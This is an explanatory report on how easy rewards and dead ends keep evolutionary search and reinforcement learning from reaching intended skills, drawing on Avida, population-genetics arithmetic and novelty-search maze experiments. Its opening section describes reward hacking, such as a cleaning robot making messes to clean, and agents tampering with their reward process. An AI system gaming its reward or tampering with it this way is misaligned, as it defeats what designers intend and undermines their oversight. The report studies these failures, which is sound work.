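# Shortcuts and stepping stones: how an easy reward can keep evolutionary search and reinforcement learning from reaching the intended skill

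## How search builds a complex skill and how a shortcut can stop it

Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning are methods for finding behaviours that nobody has programmed by hand. In both, a designer chooses a score, the computer tries many behaviours, and the ones that score well shape what it tries next. These methods are useful because scoring a behaviour is often far easier than designing it. For example, measuring how far a simulated robot has walked is simple, but writing a controller that walks is hard. However, the score only stands in for what the designer wants. Reward hacking means obtaining a high score in a way that violates the designer's intention. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns fitness for each mess it cleans and so makes new messes to clean up. Reward hacking still occurs, and *Intentmaking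 and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using the program-evolving system AlphaEvolve, lists it as a frequent failure.

Reward hacking gives the designer the wrong behaviour, and it may also stop search from ever reaching the right one. Complex behaviours usually develop from simpler ones, which search keeps because they score well. If an easy, undesired behaviour scores just as well, the simpler skills may lose their advantage, and search may never build the intended behaviour from them.

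### Two loops

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, such as 200 lists of numbers that each specify a controller for a simulated robot. In each generation, it copies some candidates with small random changes (mutations), runs the copies in the task, and gives each one a score, called its fitness. High scorers fill most of the places in the next generation, and low scorers drop out. This cycle often repeats thousands of times. The algorithm selects candidates by their current scores, regardless of what their descendants might have become.

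The selection pressure in favour of a behaviour is the advantage it gains from its score. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) traces selection pressure in general to competition for something limited, such as matter, energy or space. In most evolutionary algorithms, individuals compete only for places in the population.

Basic reinforcement learning trains a single agent rather than a population. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy and receives numerical rewards from its environment. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the aim as optimising the cumulative observed reward ("observed" because some agents can tamper with the process that produces the reward). The learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. Behaviours compete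 within the agent, as individuals do within a population, because the probabilities of the available actions add up to one, so raising the probability of one action lowers the combined probability of the others.

### Stepping stones and deception

Small random changes almost never produce a complex behaviour in one step. If they produce one at all, they do so through stepping stones, which are intermediate behaviours or designs that a small change can turn into a more complex one. In one experiment, digital organisms evolved a complex logic function only when they were also rewarded for simpler functions.

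Stepping stones often don't look like rough versions of the goal, which makes it hard for a designer to reward them directly. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, point out that the waypoints towards a solution may not increasingly resemble it, and that nobody knows them ahead of time. They cite an earlier system that evolved images for a neural network to recognise, in which the ancestors of a good image of one class often belonged to seemingly unrelated classes. Their algorithm, POET, invents obstacle courses while training simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. It solved hard courses that training from scratch did not solve, nor did a curriculum that built up to each course gradually. POET's success depended on moving walkers from one course to another.

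A task is deceptive when following the score upward leads away from the solution. The standard picture is a landscape in which height represents fitness. *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* says that a population under selection tends to take the steepest way up until it nears a local peak. To reach a higher peak, at least part of the population has to cross a valley of lower fitness.

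Deception can occur even when the score is correct. Lehman notes that search can still settle on a locally best policy that is not what the designer wanted. So when a search finds a shortcut but not the intended behaviour, the shortcut may not be the cause, because the search might have failed to reach the skill without it too. The best evidence that the shortcut blocked the skill is that the same search reaches the skill when the shortcut is removed or made unrewarding.

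Some researchers would prefer open-ended search, which is meant to keep producing new and more complex results instead of stopping at one fixed goal. According to Wang and colleagues, such a search can stall if the problems stop becoming more complex or if the solutions get stuck on problems that are solvable. A shortcut mainly risks causing the second kind of stall. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution* argues that a continued drive to evolve requires an adaptive landscape that keeps changing, which a fixed score does not provide.

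### The claim, taken apart

The claim is that search can reach a complex skill only through intermediate behaviors, which survive only if they are rewarded. By this argument, a shortcut keeps search from reaching the skill because it outcompetes those behaviors.

Huizinga and Clune (2018), in *Evolving Multimodal Robot Behavior via Many Stepping Stones*, describe how this could happen to a four-legged robot that has to learn both running and jumping. Suppose that learning to jump first is essential for becoming excellent at both, but that running is much easier to learn. Early on, some candidates run a little and others jump a little, and all score about the same. The runners then improve faster, score better and replace the jumpers. The population ends up good at running and mediocre at jumping, and it is unlikely to produce a specialised jumper again. This is a thought experiment meant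 to motivate their algorithm, so it shows only that this sequence of events is coherent. The designer wants the robot to run, so the example also illustrates that a behaviour can keep search from reaching a skill without being a cheat.

Each link can fail. The skill may have another route that avoids the lost intermediates. Intermediates may persist without paying (the arithmetic below suggests this is easier than it sounds). And a shortcut may spread through the whole population without pushing anything out, if a candidate can have the shortcut and the intermediates together. Four conditions, which are this report's own analysis, make the claim testable in a particular case:

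1. Search finds the shortcut earlier than the intended behaviour.
2. The shortcut pays at least as much as the intermediates.
3. The shortcut leaves no further reward for having the intermediates, either because it excludes them or because the score is already at its ceiling.
4. All candidates compete for the same places.

The timing condition has a close parallel in population genetics. Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, modelled a race between a mutation that helps immediately and a two-mutation route that gives a larger benefit in the end but whose first mutation is useless or harmful. In small populations the easy mutation in effect sets a time limit, because once it is established it spreads quickly and the original type, from which the complex route has to start, dies out. Populations of intermediate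 size are the most likely to take the easy route. In smaller ones the first mutation of the complex route sometimes spreads by chance, and larger ones produce so many mutants that the double mutation can appear before the easy one has taken over. Ochs and Desai assume that the two routes exclude each other, so their result applies to shortcuts that a candidate cannot combine with the intermediate steps of the complex route.

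The larger the shortcut's reward, the greater the disadvantage for intermediate versions of the skill. If the shortcut brings less reward than these intermediates, individuals that carry them can still come to outnumber those that carry the shortcut, and being found early gives the shortcut little advantage. A shortcut can bring far less reward than the finished skill and still bring more than any partial version of it.

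The condition about further reward covers a stronger and a weaker case. In the stronger case, the shortcut excludes the intermediates, so a candidate has to give up the shortcut to get them, and its score drops. In the weaker case, the score is already at its ceiling, so a candidate that gains the intermediates keeps the same score. *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks* (2018) suggests that sustained pressure towards complexity may require benefits measured relative to the current population instead of on a fixed scale, as when competitors have to keep outdoing each other. The same paper describes a disadvantage that grows with the amount of structure an organism has to maintain against mutation. Under a ceiling, nothing offsets that disadvantage, so intermediates would tend to decay even though selection is not actively removing them.

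Huizinga and Clune's algorithm is the clearest example of how to keep candidates with different skills from competing for the same places. It creates a separate bin for every combination of subtasks (running, jumping, running and jumping) and lets candidates compete only within a bin, so an average jumper never has to beat a good runner. Splitting a population without regard to skill is a weaker measure and works differently. In *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, Bitbol and Schwab (2014) studied identical groups linked by migration. They found that subdivision significantly speeds up the crossing of fitness valleys only when intermediates take over an isolated group one after another by chance, which generally requires small groups.

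When a search does end up full of shortcuts, there are three outcomes to tell apart:

- Search never finds the intended behaviour.
- Search finds it, and the shortcut then displaces it.
- Search finds it and keeps it beside the shortcut.

A blocked path can explain why the intended behaviour is missing only if search never found it. If the behaviour appeared and then vanished, the path was open and the problem is what selection kept. If the intended behaviour and the shortcut both survive, the designer's main problem is picking out the right candidate. The final population looks the same in the first two cases, in that the intended behaviour is missing from it. Telling them apart requires records from during the run, which published experiments do not always include.

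### A five-step skill in numbers

The time it takes to evolve a skill depends strongly on how much its intermediate steps are rewarded, as a small calculation shows. The arithmetic is this report's own and uses formulas from population genetics. The population has $N = 200$ members, and the skill needs five mutations in a fixed order. Each birth has a chance $\mu = 0.01$ of adding the next mutation, so about two new carriers of that mutation appear per generation.

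Suppose first that every step gives a 10% advantage. Most new carriers' lines still die out by chance. Ochs and Desai put the chance that a mutation with a small advantage $s$ takes over at about $2s$, which here is one in five, so a carrier whose line lasts turns up every two or three generations. Its descendants double roughly every seven generations and take a little over 50 generations to grow from one to 200. Five rounds of waiting and growth take just under 300 generations. The total is probably in the hundreds, but the exact figure is rough because the next mutation can arise before the last one has finished spreading, which shortens the process, and growth slows as the newcomers fill the population, which lengthens it.

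Now suppose that carriers of only some of the five mutations leave no offspring. All five mutations must then occur in the same birth, which has a probability of $0.01^5$, or one in ten billion. With 200 births per generation, this takes about 50 million generations on average.

Total sterility is an extreme assumption. For milder handicaps there is a theory by Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*. If partial carriers have a disadvantage $\delta$, a line of them dwindles and produces about $1/\delta$ carriers in total before it dies out. With a 50% disadvantage that makes two. Each has a chance $\mu$ of adding the next mutation, so a line gets to the next step with a probability of about $\mu/\delta = 0.02$. First-step carriers arise at a rate of $N\mu = 2$ per generation, and four more steps have to follow:

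$$N\mu\left(\frac{\mu}{\delta}\right)^4 = 2 \times 0.02^4 \approx 3.2 \times 10^{-7}$$

This is one success in about 3 million generations. The table adds two cases in between.

| Effect of each intermediate step | Approximate wait for the full skill |
|---|---|
| 10% advantage | some hundreds of generations |
| no effect | at most about 500 generations |
| 10% disadvantage | several thousand generations |
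| 50% disadvantage | 3 million generations |
| no offspring | 50 million generations |

The row for steps with no effect is surprising. Any line of descent that survives picks up a step every 100 generations on average, whether or not the step helps, so five steps take about 500 generations. Weissman and colleagues make the more general point that a large population can cross even a wide valley remarkably quickly when the intermediates are close to neutral. This counts against the claim that intermediates survive only if they give an advantage. In this model, removing their advantage hardly delays the skill, but giving them a real disadvantage does.

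But that conclusion assumes that mutations never undo a step already taken. In most programs and neural networks, random changes probably break a working part far more often than they build the next one. If breaking were ten times as common as building, the wait in the neutral case would rise to at least several thousand generations, about the same as for a 10% disadvantage.

Three other assumptions move the numbers:

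- The two longest waits treat the first candidate with all five mutations as certain to take over. Weissman and colleagues multiply by its chance of doing so. If the full skill has only a 10% advantage over the rest of the population, both waits grow five- to tenfold.
- The order of the mutations is fixed. If any order works and all partial combinations are equally harmful, there are $5! = 120$ routes, and the 3 million generations shrink to about 26,000. The 50 million stay as they are, since order plays no part when everything happens in one birth.
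- Candidates do not exchange parts. Algorithms that recombine two parents can bring separately evolved pieces together, and these formulas do not describe them.

Weissman and colleagues simulated skills that require two or three mutations, with 500 runs per setting, and the results agreed well with their theory. Applying the theory to five steps is an extrapolation, and the exact figures are not very reliable. But the gap between hundreds and millions is large enough to remain after most of these corrections, although allowing the mutations to occur in any order closes a good part of it.

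A shortcut can move a skill from the top of this table towards the bottom, because selection compares a candidate with its current rivals. Suppose a shortcut one mutation away doubles the score, and no candidate can have both the shortcut and part of the skill. Once the shortcut has spread, a candidate with part of the skill goes from a 10% advantage over its rivals to a disadvantage of roughly 50%, although its own score has not changed. Even if the complete skill appears after the long wait, selection removes it right away unless it outscores the shortcut.

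If a candidate can have both the shortcut and the steps toward the skill, the shortcut does much less harm. It soon spreads to the whole population, but a candidate that also takes the first step still outscores the rest. If the effects multiply, its advantage remains 10% and the wait does not change. If they add, a step is still worth 10 points, but the base has risen from 100 to 200, so the advantage falls to 5% and the wait grows from just under 300 generations to about 550. The designer still has to deal with the shortcut, but search can still reach the skill. However, once the score has reached its maximum, the steps earn nothing, and their survival depends on how fast random changes break them.

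The same arithmetic applies loosely to reinforcement learning. A policy might learn to take the shortcut's action with 99% probability at each decision, while the intended behaviour requires five other actions in a row and is rewarded only at the end. If the choices are independent, the policy tries that sequence once in ten billion attempts, the same figure as for five coinciding mutations. A single policy also has no population in which half-learned alternatives could survive, so it almost automatically meets the condition about shared places unless the designer stores earlier versions or trains several policies separately.

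## Digital organisms that need simple functions before complex ones

The five-step calculation treats a skill as a row of identical mutations, but real programs are not built that way. Researchers can study the same question in real programs with Avida, a software platform for experiments on evolution. Avida holds a population of digital organisms, which are short computer programs that mutate because they copy themselves imperfectly. They compete for processor time, and a program can get more of it by computing logic functions that the researchers choose to reward. The researchers can therefore stop rewarding the simple functions and see whether a complex one still evolves.

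### How programs compete in Avida

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how evolution builds complex abilities. They started each population with 3,600 copies of one hand-written program of 50 instructions. Fifteen of the instructions made the program copy itself, and the other 35 did nothing. Each program ran on its own simulated processor, which stored strings of 32 zeros and ones. About one in every four or five copies of the starting program contained a mutation. Mutations replaced one of the 26 possible instructions with another, or removed or added an instruction. Each new program took over its parent's cell or a neighboring cell on a grid, killing the program already there.

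A program's fitness in Avida is how fast it reproduces, and no separate step ranks the candidates and picks the best. Its speed depends on how much processor time it receives and how much it needs to make a copy. Every program receives a basic allowance of processor time in proportion to its length, and it can multiply this allowance by reading in strings and writing out the correct result of a logic function.

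The language's only logic instruction is NAND, which gives 0 where both inputs are 1 and 1 everywhere else. Programs have to build all other logic functions from NANDs, and the reward for a function doubles with each additional NAND in the minimum needed to build it.

| Functions | NANDs needed | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR_N | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND_N | 3 | 8 |
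| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

A program that computes several functions gets the product of their multipliers. All eight simpler functions together multiply its processing time by about a million, and adding EQU raises this to about 34 million. A program is rewarded only once in its life for each function, and gets no reward for a function if any of the 32 digits in its output is wrong.

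EQU ("equals") compares two strings and gives 1 wherever they match and 0 wherever they differ. One way to build it from five NANDs is to compute NOT A, NOT B, A OR B (the NAND of the two NOTs) and A NAND B, and then take the NAND of the last two results:

| A | B | NOT A | NOT B | A OR B | A NAND B | EQU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
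| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each column leading to EQU is a function that earns its own reward. Besides computing the five NANDs, a program has to read, store and output the strings in the right order, and the shortest program that Lenski and colleagues could write for EQU had 19 instructions. No single mutation enables the starting program to perform even the simplest function.

### Taking the reward away from the simple functions

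Lenski and colleagues let 50 populations evolve for about 16,000 generations with rewards for all nine functions, and 23 of them evolved EQU. Another 50 populations could earn a reward only for EQU, and none of them evolved it. The difference is far too large to be chance. The EQU-only populations had shorter generations and tried more programs, averaging about 21 million different ones, against 12 million in the populations with all rewards. Zero successes in 50 runs is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%, and longer runs might have produced EQU.

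The simple functions helped because programs reused their instructions to compute EQU. Lenski and colleagues took the first program to compute EQU in one population and replaced each of its 60 instructions in turn with a blank. Replacing any one of 35 instructions eliminated EQU, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. A single mutation had completed EQU, but it worked only because more than two dozen other evolved instructions were already in place.

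In the five-step calculation, steps with no effect caused almost no delay, but only because mutations never undid them. In Avida, most mutations are harmful or neutral, so a program that gains NOT without being rewarded for it will probably lose it. Computing NOT also takes processor time that the program could use to copy itself.

The populations did not need any particular simple function to evolve EQU. Lenski and colleagues tested 36 further reward schemes, covering every way of leaving one or two of the eight simpler functions unrewarded, with ten populations each. EQU evolved at least once under every scheme, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall (34%). The rate was 46% when every function was rewarded, and the gap could be chance. A shortcut that removed the advantage of one or two simple functions would therefore probably not hinder the evolution of EQU much. It would have to devalue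 most of them, though exactly how many is unclear because no scheme rewarded between one and five simple functions.

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function whose simpler parts were also useful. They reply that this is what evolutionary theory requires. The reply seems right for biology, but it is less reassuring for someone designing a search, who usually doesn't know which stepping stones to reward. The experimenters did know, because they knew that every function can be built from NANDs.

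A more serious limitation is that the rewards are so large. Even the smallest one doubles a program's processor time. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, a critical paper, notes that benefits this large are extremely rare in nature. It reports that chance comes to dominate in Avida when a mutation changes fitness by about 20% or less, and that selection has no effect at all on changes of up to 7.5–10%. This threshold is surprisingly high, since in the five-step calculation a 10% advantage gave each new carrier a one-in-five chance of taking over. If the threshold is right, intermediate functions need large rewards for selection to favor them.

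The experiment does not test a shortcut, because the researchers, not a rival behaviour, removed the reward for intermediates. The EQU-only populations clearly met one of the four conditions from the previous section, since all programs competed for the same places. They also had no reward left for intermediates, as a shortcut is supposed to bring about. But no behaviour in them was early, easy and highly rewarded. Faster copying comes closest, but it was available to both groups of populations, so it can't explain why only one group evolved EQU.

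The experiment does support the second half of the argument, that search does not reach the complex function if the intermediates lose their advantage. It is also a good example of easy rewards that do not keep search from reaching complex functions. In the populations with all rewards, NOT and NAND were easy to find and well rewarded, but a program could keep them and still multiply its processor time by adding further functions.

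### Harmful mutations as stepping stones

Lineages that evolved EQU sometimes lost fitness along the way. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, EQU appeared 111 steps after the starting program, where a step is a birth with at least one mutation. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. One of the harmful mutations destroyed the NAND function and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs carried it, but the next mutation in the line produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first EQU program, EQU disappeared. In five of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five EQU depended on it.

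In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that completed EQU also destroyed at least one simpler function. In the closely studied population, it destroyed AND. Losing AND divided the program's processor time by four, but gaining EQU multiplied it by 32, so the program ended up with eight times as much. If EQU had only doubled the time, the same mutation would have halved the program's total, and selection would have removed it. The simpler functions thus supplied the material for EQU, and the large reward for EQU made up for losing some of them.

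*On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (Covert, 2010) describes a case much closer to a shortcut. In one population, a small change to the loop that programs use to copy themselves shortened reproduction time and spread very successfully, but it made EQU difficult or impossible to evolve. Then a mutation undid the speed-up and lowered fitness by 9%. A neutral mutation followed, and then one that produced EQU and raised fitness eightfold. When Covert tested that last mutation in a program that still had the speed-up, it reduced fitness by 99%.

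The speed-up meets all four conditions. It came before EQU, it gave programs higher fitness than they had without it, a program could not combine it with the mutation for EQU, and all the programs competed in one population. It still did not block EQU permanently, probably mainly because losing it reduced fitness only slightly. By the rule used in the five-step calculation, a line with a 9% handicap produces about eleven carriers before it dies out, and each is another chance for the right mutation. When Covert reran evolution from the program that still had the speed-up, populations reached EQU by three different paths. A speed-up that doubled fitness would have been much harder to lose. Covert picked out this one case for close study, so it shows that such a block can occur but not how common it is.

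Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, compared normal populations with populations in which the software prevented all harmful mutations. The normal populations reached significantly higher fitness, although few harmful mutations proved useful. In Covert's own account of the study, 50 populations evolved for 45,000 generations each, and only 36 harmful mutations later turned into an advantage. Eleven of those were necessary for the population to continue improving. The benefit of allowing harmful mutations shrank or vanished when Covert and colleagues raised or lowered the mutation rate substantially.

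A simple function can also limit a complex one after both have evolved. In *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015) started with programs that could already compute EQU and rewarded them each time they did so. In some of these programs, EQU shared instructions with AND. When the researchers also penalised programs for computing AND, some populations lost AND and then improved at EQU more than any others. The penalty changed the fitness landscape so that populations could cross what would otherwise have been a valley. Because the search had already found EQU, the penalty only helped to improve it. But the result suggests that a designer may have to reward a stepping stone at one stage and stop rewarding it, or even penalise it, at another.

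### Hosts, parasites and a simple function that is good enough

In all these experiments, computing EQU brought the largest reward. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) removed that incentive. The host organisms needed a resource to reproduce and could obtain it by computing any one of the nine functions, and a hard function brought no more of it than an easy one. The first host could compute only NOT, which was enough for it to reproduce when there were no parasites.

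The researchers let 50 host populations evolve alone and 50 together with parasites. A parasite is a program that runs inside a host and takes 80% of the host's processor time. It can infect a host only if the two compute at least one function in common. For example, a parasite that computes only NOT can infect a host that computes NOT, but not one that computes only AND.

EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them. Hosts without parasites still became slightly more complex over time. Zaman and colleagues explain this as a random walk with a lower limit: a host that computes nothing can't reproduce, so a host that computes only NOT can only drift towards harder functions.

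The parasites pushed hosts as far as EQU by becoming generalists. If each parasite had used only one function, hosts could have escaped by switching from NOT to NAND, which is just as simple, then back to NOT once the parasites caught up, and so on forever. NAND was in fact the first new function in the great majority of cases. But a single parasite often computed four or five functions, including ones that most hosts had already abandoned, which Zaman and colleagues call the parasites' "memory". Old functions therefore remained dangerous, and the new ones still left for hosts to find were mostly harder. Hosts usually computed only one function at a time, since every additional function would have exposed them to more parasites.

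Zaman and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the process:

- They replaced the two populations with single programs. In each of 50 rounds they picked one mutant host that resisted the current parasite and then one mutant parasite that could infect it. Without a population to preserve generalists, the hosts became no more complex than hosts evolving alone.
- They removed the parasites halfway through. The hosts lost much of their complexity, though they stayed above the level of hosts that had never met a parasite.
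- They froze the parasites, using the mixture of types from the midpoint of an earlier run and preventing it from evolving further. The hosts became more complex than hosts evolving alone, but less complex than hosts whose parasites could respond.
- They replayed the changing mixture of parasites from an earlier run. This had a similar intermediate effect, and 30 host populations drove the replayed parasites extinct.

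The last two treatments resemble two ways of penalising shortcuts. Frozen parasites act as a fixed list of penalties, and replayed parasites as a list that changes on a schedule. Both helped, but neither worked as well as penalties that responded to what the hosts were doing. A changing environment can still have lasting effects. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, a more recent study in Avida, finds that some kinds of change lead populations to evolve mutation rates and genomes that make further innovation easier. Zaman and colleagues found a similar effect in their hosts. Mutations that swap one function for another in a single step were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites.

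If EQU is taken as the intended behaviour, then NOT is a shortcut for hosts without parasites, and it meets all four conditions. The hosts could perform NOT from the beginning, and it brought as much reward as any intermediate function. Performing one function already brought the full reward, so hosts gained nothing more by performing others. All hosts also shared one well-mixed population. As expected from these conditions, EQU evolved in 0 of 50 runs.

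One reason to be careful with this result is that the hosts may have had trouble keeping EQU as well as reaching it. Zaman and colleagues also started populations from a host that could already compute EQU. Without parasites, complexity fell to about the same low level as in populations started from NOT. So even a population that found EQU would probably have lost it, because EQU brought no advantage over easier functions. With parasites, complexity also fell quickly at first, as hosts escaped infection by switching to simple functions, but it levelled off higher once those functions no longer protected them.

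The other reason is that parasites, besides removing the net benefit of NOT, give an advantage to whichever kind of host is currently rare, which keeps different kinds alive side by side. In the populations with parasites, the surviving hosts typically shared a last common ancestor from the first 3% of the run. Without parasites, that ancestor typically lived about 70% of the way through, which means that a single line had replaced all others late in the run. The parasites thus weakened both the reward for the shortcut and the competition of all candidates for the same places, and we can't tell from the experiment how much each change contributed.

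A better-controlled test would keep the rewards that Lenski and colleagues used, under which 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU, and add one easy function. That function would earn as much reward as several intermediate functions together, and no program could perform it alongside them. If EQU then stopped evolving, the added function would be the cause. None of these experiments included such a treatment.

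## Maze robots drawn into dead ends

None of the Avida experiments added a highly rewarded alternative to a skill that search could otherwise reach. A maze with a dead end close to its goal comes nearer to doing so. Lehman and Stanley evolved simulated robots in two such mazes in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008) and added several variations in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011).

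Six of the robot's sensors measure the distance to obstacles, and four more act as a rough compass towards the goal. A neural network turns these readings into steering and thrust. The networks evolve under NEAT, an algorithm that starts with very small networks and lets mutations add nodes and connections. Each robot gets 400 time steps, and its fitness is

$$f = 300 - d$$

where $d$ is its distance from the goal, in a straight line, when time runs out. The 300 only keeps fitness positive. A run keeps a population of 250 robots and stops when one of them finishes within five units of the goal, or after 250,000 trials.

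### Why selection discards the right route

In an invented maze, the robot starts at (0, 0) and the goal is at (0, 100). A corridor leads straight towards the goal but ends at a wall at (0, 80). The route to the goal goes 100 units right, 100 up and 100 left.

A robot that stays at the start scores 200. One that drives towards the goal gains a point for every unit it covers until it reaches the wall with a score of 280, so its descendants soon fill most of the population. A robot that has gone 60 units along the true route is about 117 units from the goal and scores 183, less than a robot that never moved. By the first corner, its score has fallen to 159. It would have to cover 280 of the route's 300 units to match the score of the robots at the wall.

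The skill of driving the whole route has to build up over many generations, but the robots that have learned part of it rank near the bottom in each one. The robots at the wall can't easily get out either, because they lose a point for every unit they back up.

The dead end meets the first three conditions for a blocking shortcut: it is easy to find, it scores higher than the intermediates, and a robot can't end up both there and on the true route. The fourth condition, that all candidates compete for the same places in the population, holds only partly. NEAT groups networks by structure and reduces competition between groups. But robots with very different networks can end up at the same wall, so this grouping does not reserve places for robots on the true route.

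### Selecting for difference

Lehman and Stanley's remedy was novelty search, which replaces fitness with a measure of how much a robot's behaviour differs from what search has already produced. The rest of NEAT stays the same. The method has four parts:

1. A behaviour characterisation reduces each robot's run to a few numbers. In the maze these are the coordinates of its final position.
2. The novelty score of a robot $x$ is its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ in the space of behaviours: $$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$ The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of past robots. Lehman and Stanley used $k = 15$.
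3. A robot enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold, initially 3.0. The threshold falls by 5% if 2,500 trials pass without a new entry, and rises by 20% if more than four robots enter in that time. Any robot also has a 0.1% chance of entering regardless of its score.
4. The robots with the highest novelty reproduce. The algorithm checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to know when to stop.

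Here are five robots in the invented maze, with $k = 2$ and an empty archive to keep the sums short:

| Robot | Final position | Distance to goal | Fitness | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at the wall | (0, 80) | 20 | 280 | 3.5 |
| B, near the wall | (0, 76) | 24 | 276 | 4.5 |
| C, near the wall | (3, 80) | 20.2 | 279.8 | 4 |
| D, still at the start | (0, 0) | 100 | 200 | 68 |
| E, on the true route | (60, 0) | 116.6 | 183.4 | 78.4 |

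Robot A, for example, is 3 units from C and 4 from B, so its novelty is the average, 3.5. E is 60 units from D and 96.8 from B, so its novelty is 78.4. E has the lowest fitness of the five robots but the highest novelty, so it now reproduces.

E loses its advantage once two of its descendants finish 3 units away from it. Its novelty then drops to 3, while a robot that reaches the corner at (100, 0) scores about 40. The reward therefore shifts to robots that get farther along the route. The archive is meant to stop the search from revisiting the same places. Without it, the dead end would count as new again as soon as the population had left it.

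### What the mazes showed

Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times per maze. As a control, they ran NEAT with random scores, so that selection had no direction.

| Robots selected by | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random score | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Both mazes have dead ends near the goal. In the easier maze, a robot can beat the dead end's score by travelling part of the way along a more difficult path. The dead ends there seem only to have slowed search down: selection by fitness needed about 56,000 trials on average, and selection by novelty about 18,000. In the harder maze, search has to pass through areas of much lower fitness. Runs stop at the first success, so in a failed run no robot ever solved the maze. The final positions in typical fitness-driven runs cluster around the dead ends,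 which fits the explanation above.

In the random control, scores gave robots no reward for entering the dead ends, but 36 of 40 runs still failed to solve the harder maze. Removing the shortcut's reward was therefore not enough to make the skill easy to find. However, random scores also remove any help that fitness gives, and the easier maze shows that this help can be large. A cleaner test would keep selection by fitness and either seal the dead ends or measure distance along the corridors instead of in a straight line. Lehman and Stanley did neither. I would conclude only that the dead ends in the harder maze cancelled whatever help the score would otherwise have given, and that search needed some positive reward for the intermediate steps.

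Lehman and Stanley found a similar result outside mazes when they evolved a simulated two-legged walker, 50 times with each method. Walkers selected for novelty covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected for distance travelled. More than 40% of the runs that selected for distance settled on gaits of fewer than four steps.

### Do ambitious goals mislead search in general?

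In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) draw the much broader conclusion that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves". Fitness functions usually reward closeness or resemblance to the goal, which stepping stones often lack. They argue that this mismatch gets worse as goals become more ambitious.

Part of the evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where users evolve pictures by choosing the ones they like. Users have found pictures of cars, faces and butterflies, mostly by evolving them from pictures that looked like something else. Users who aim for a particular kind of picture often fail. Lehman and Stanley also cite a study by Woolley and Stanley in which Picbreeder's algorithm could not effectively evolve the site's pictures again when they were set as targets.

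This last comparison is less fair than it looks, because Picbreeder's users could find any recognisable pictures, while the targeted search had to find one particular picture, which is much harder with any method.

Their definition of deception also makes the conclusion easier to reach. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm does not solve it in a reasonable time. By that definition nearly every very hard problem is deceptive, including one where the score gives no guidance. The dead end is a more specific problem, because the score there rewards robots for going the wrong way.

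Another experiment in the paper tested the claim on 360 randomly generated mazes, with ten runs per method in each. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than selection by fitness and coped better as the routes got longer. Its success rate still fell, however, and no method reliably solved more than a few of the mazes whose shortest route exceeded 80 steps. Novelty search is therefore better at getting past dead ends, but Lehman and Stanley themselves say it is no panacea, and it does not guarantee reaching a distant goal.

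### Where novelty search gets lost

Novelty search can have shortcuts of its own. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the harder maze, robots could score as novel by wandering into the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Selecting for fitness did no better, succeeding in 2 of 100.

Adding measurements need not slow novelty search down. When Lehman and Stanley recorded a robot's position 200 times per run, giving a behaviour space of 400 dimensions, novelty search still solved the enclosed maze about as quickly as before. They suggest that NEAT helps by trying simple networks first, since aimless behaviour usually requires a complicated one. The result may not carry over to other tasks. *BR-NS* (2021) points out that in spaces with many dimensions, a point's nearest and furthest neighbours are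 often almost equally far away, which makes a score based on nearest neighbours less meaningful. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) warns about vast behaviour spaces and measurements unrelated to the task.

The success of novelty search depends heavily on which behaviours the measurements treat as the same. When Lehman and Stanley used fitness as the behaviour characterisation, novelty search solved the harder maze in only 11 of 40 runs. In the invented maze, a robot at (20, 100) has almost finished the true route, but it is 20 units from the goal, just like robot A at the wall. If fitness were the only measure, the two robots would be treated as identical, and the one at (20, 100) would get no reward for novelty.

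The designer still has to know something about the task, because choosing final position as the measurement assumes that places are what matter in a maze. *Agent Spaces* (2021) treats the subjectivity of this choice as a basic weakness of the method. The choice still requires less knowledge than the route would, because final position doesn't indicate which places lead to the goal.

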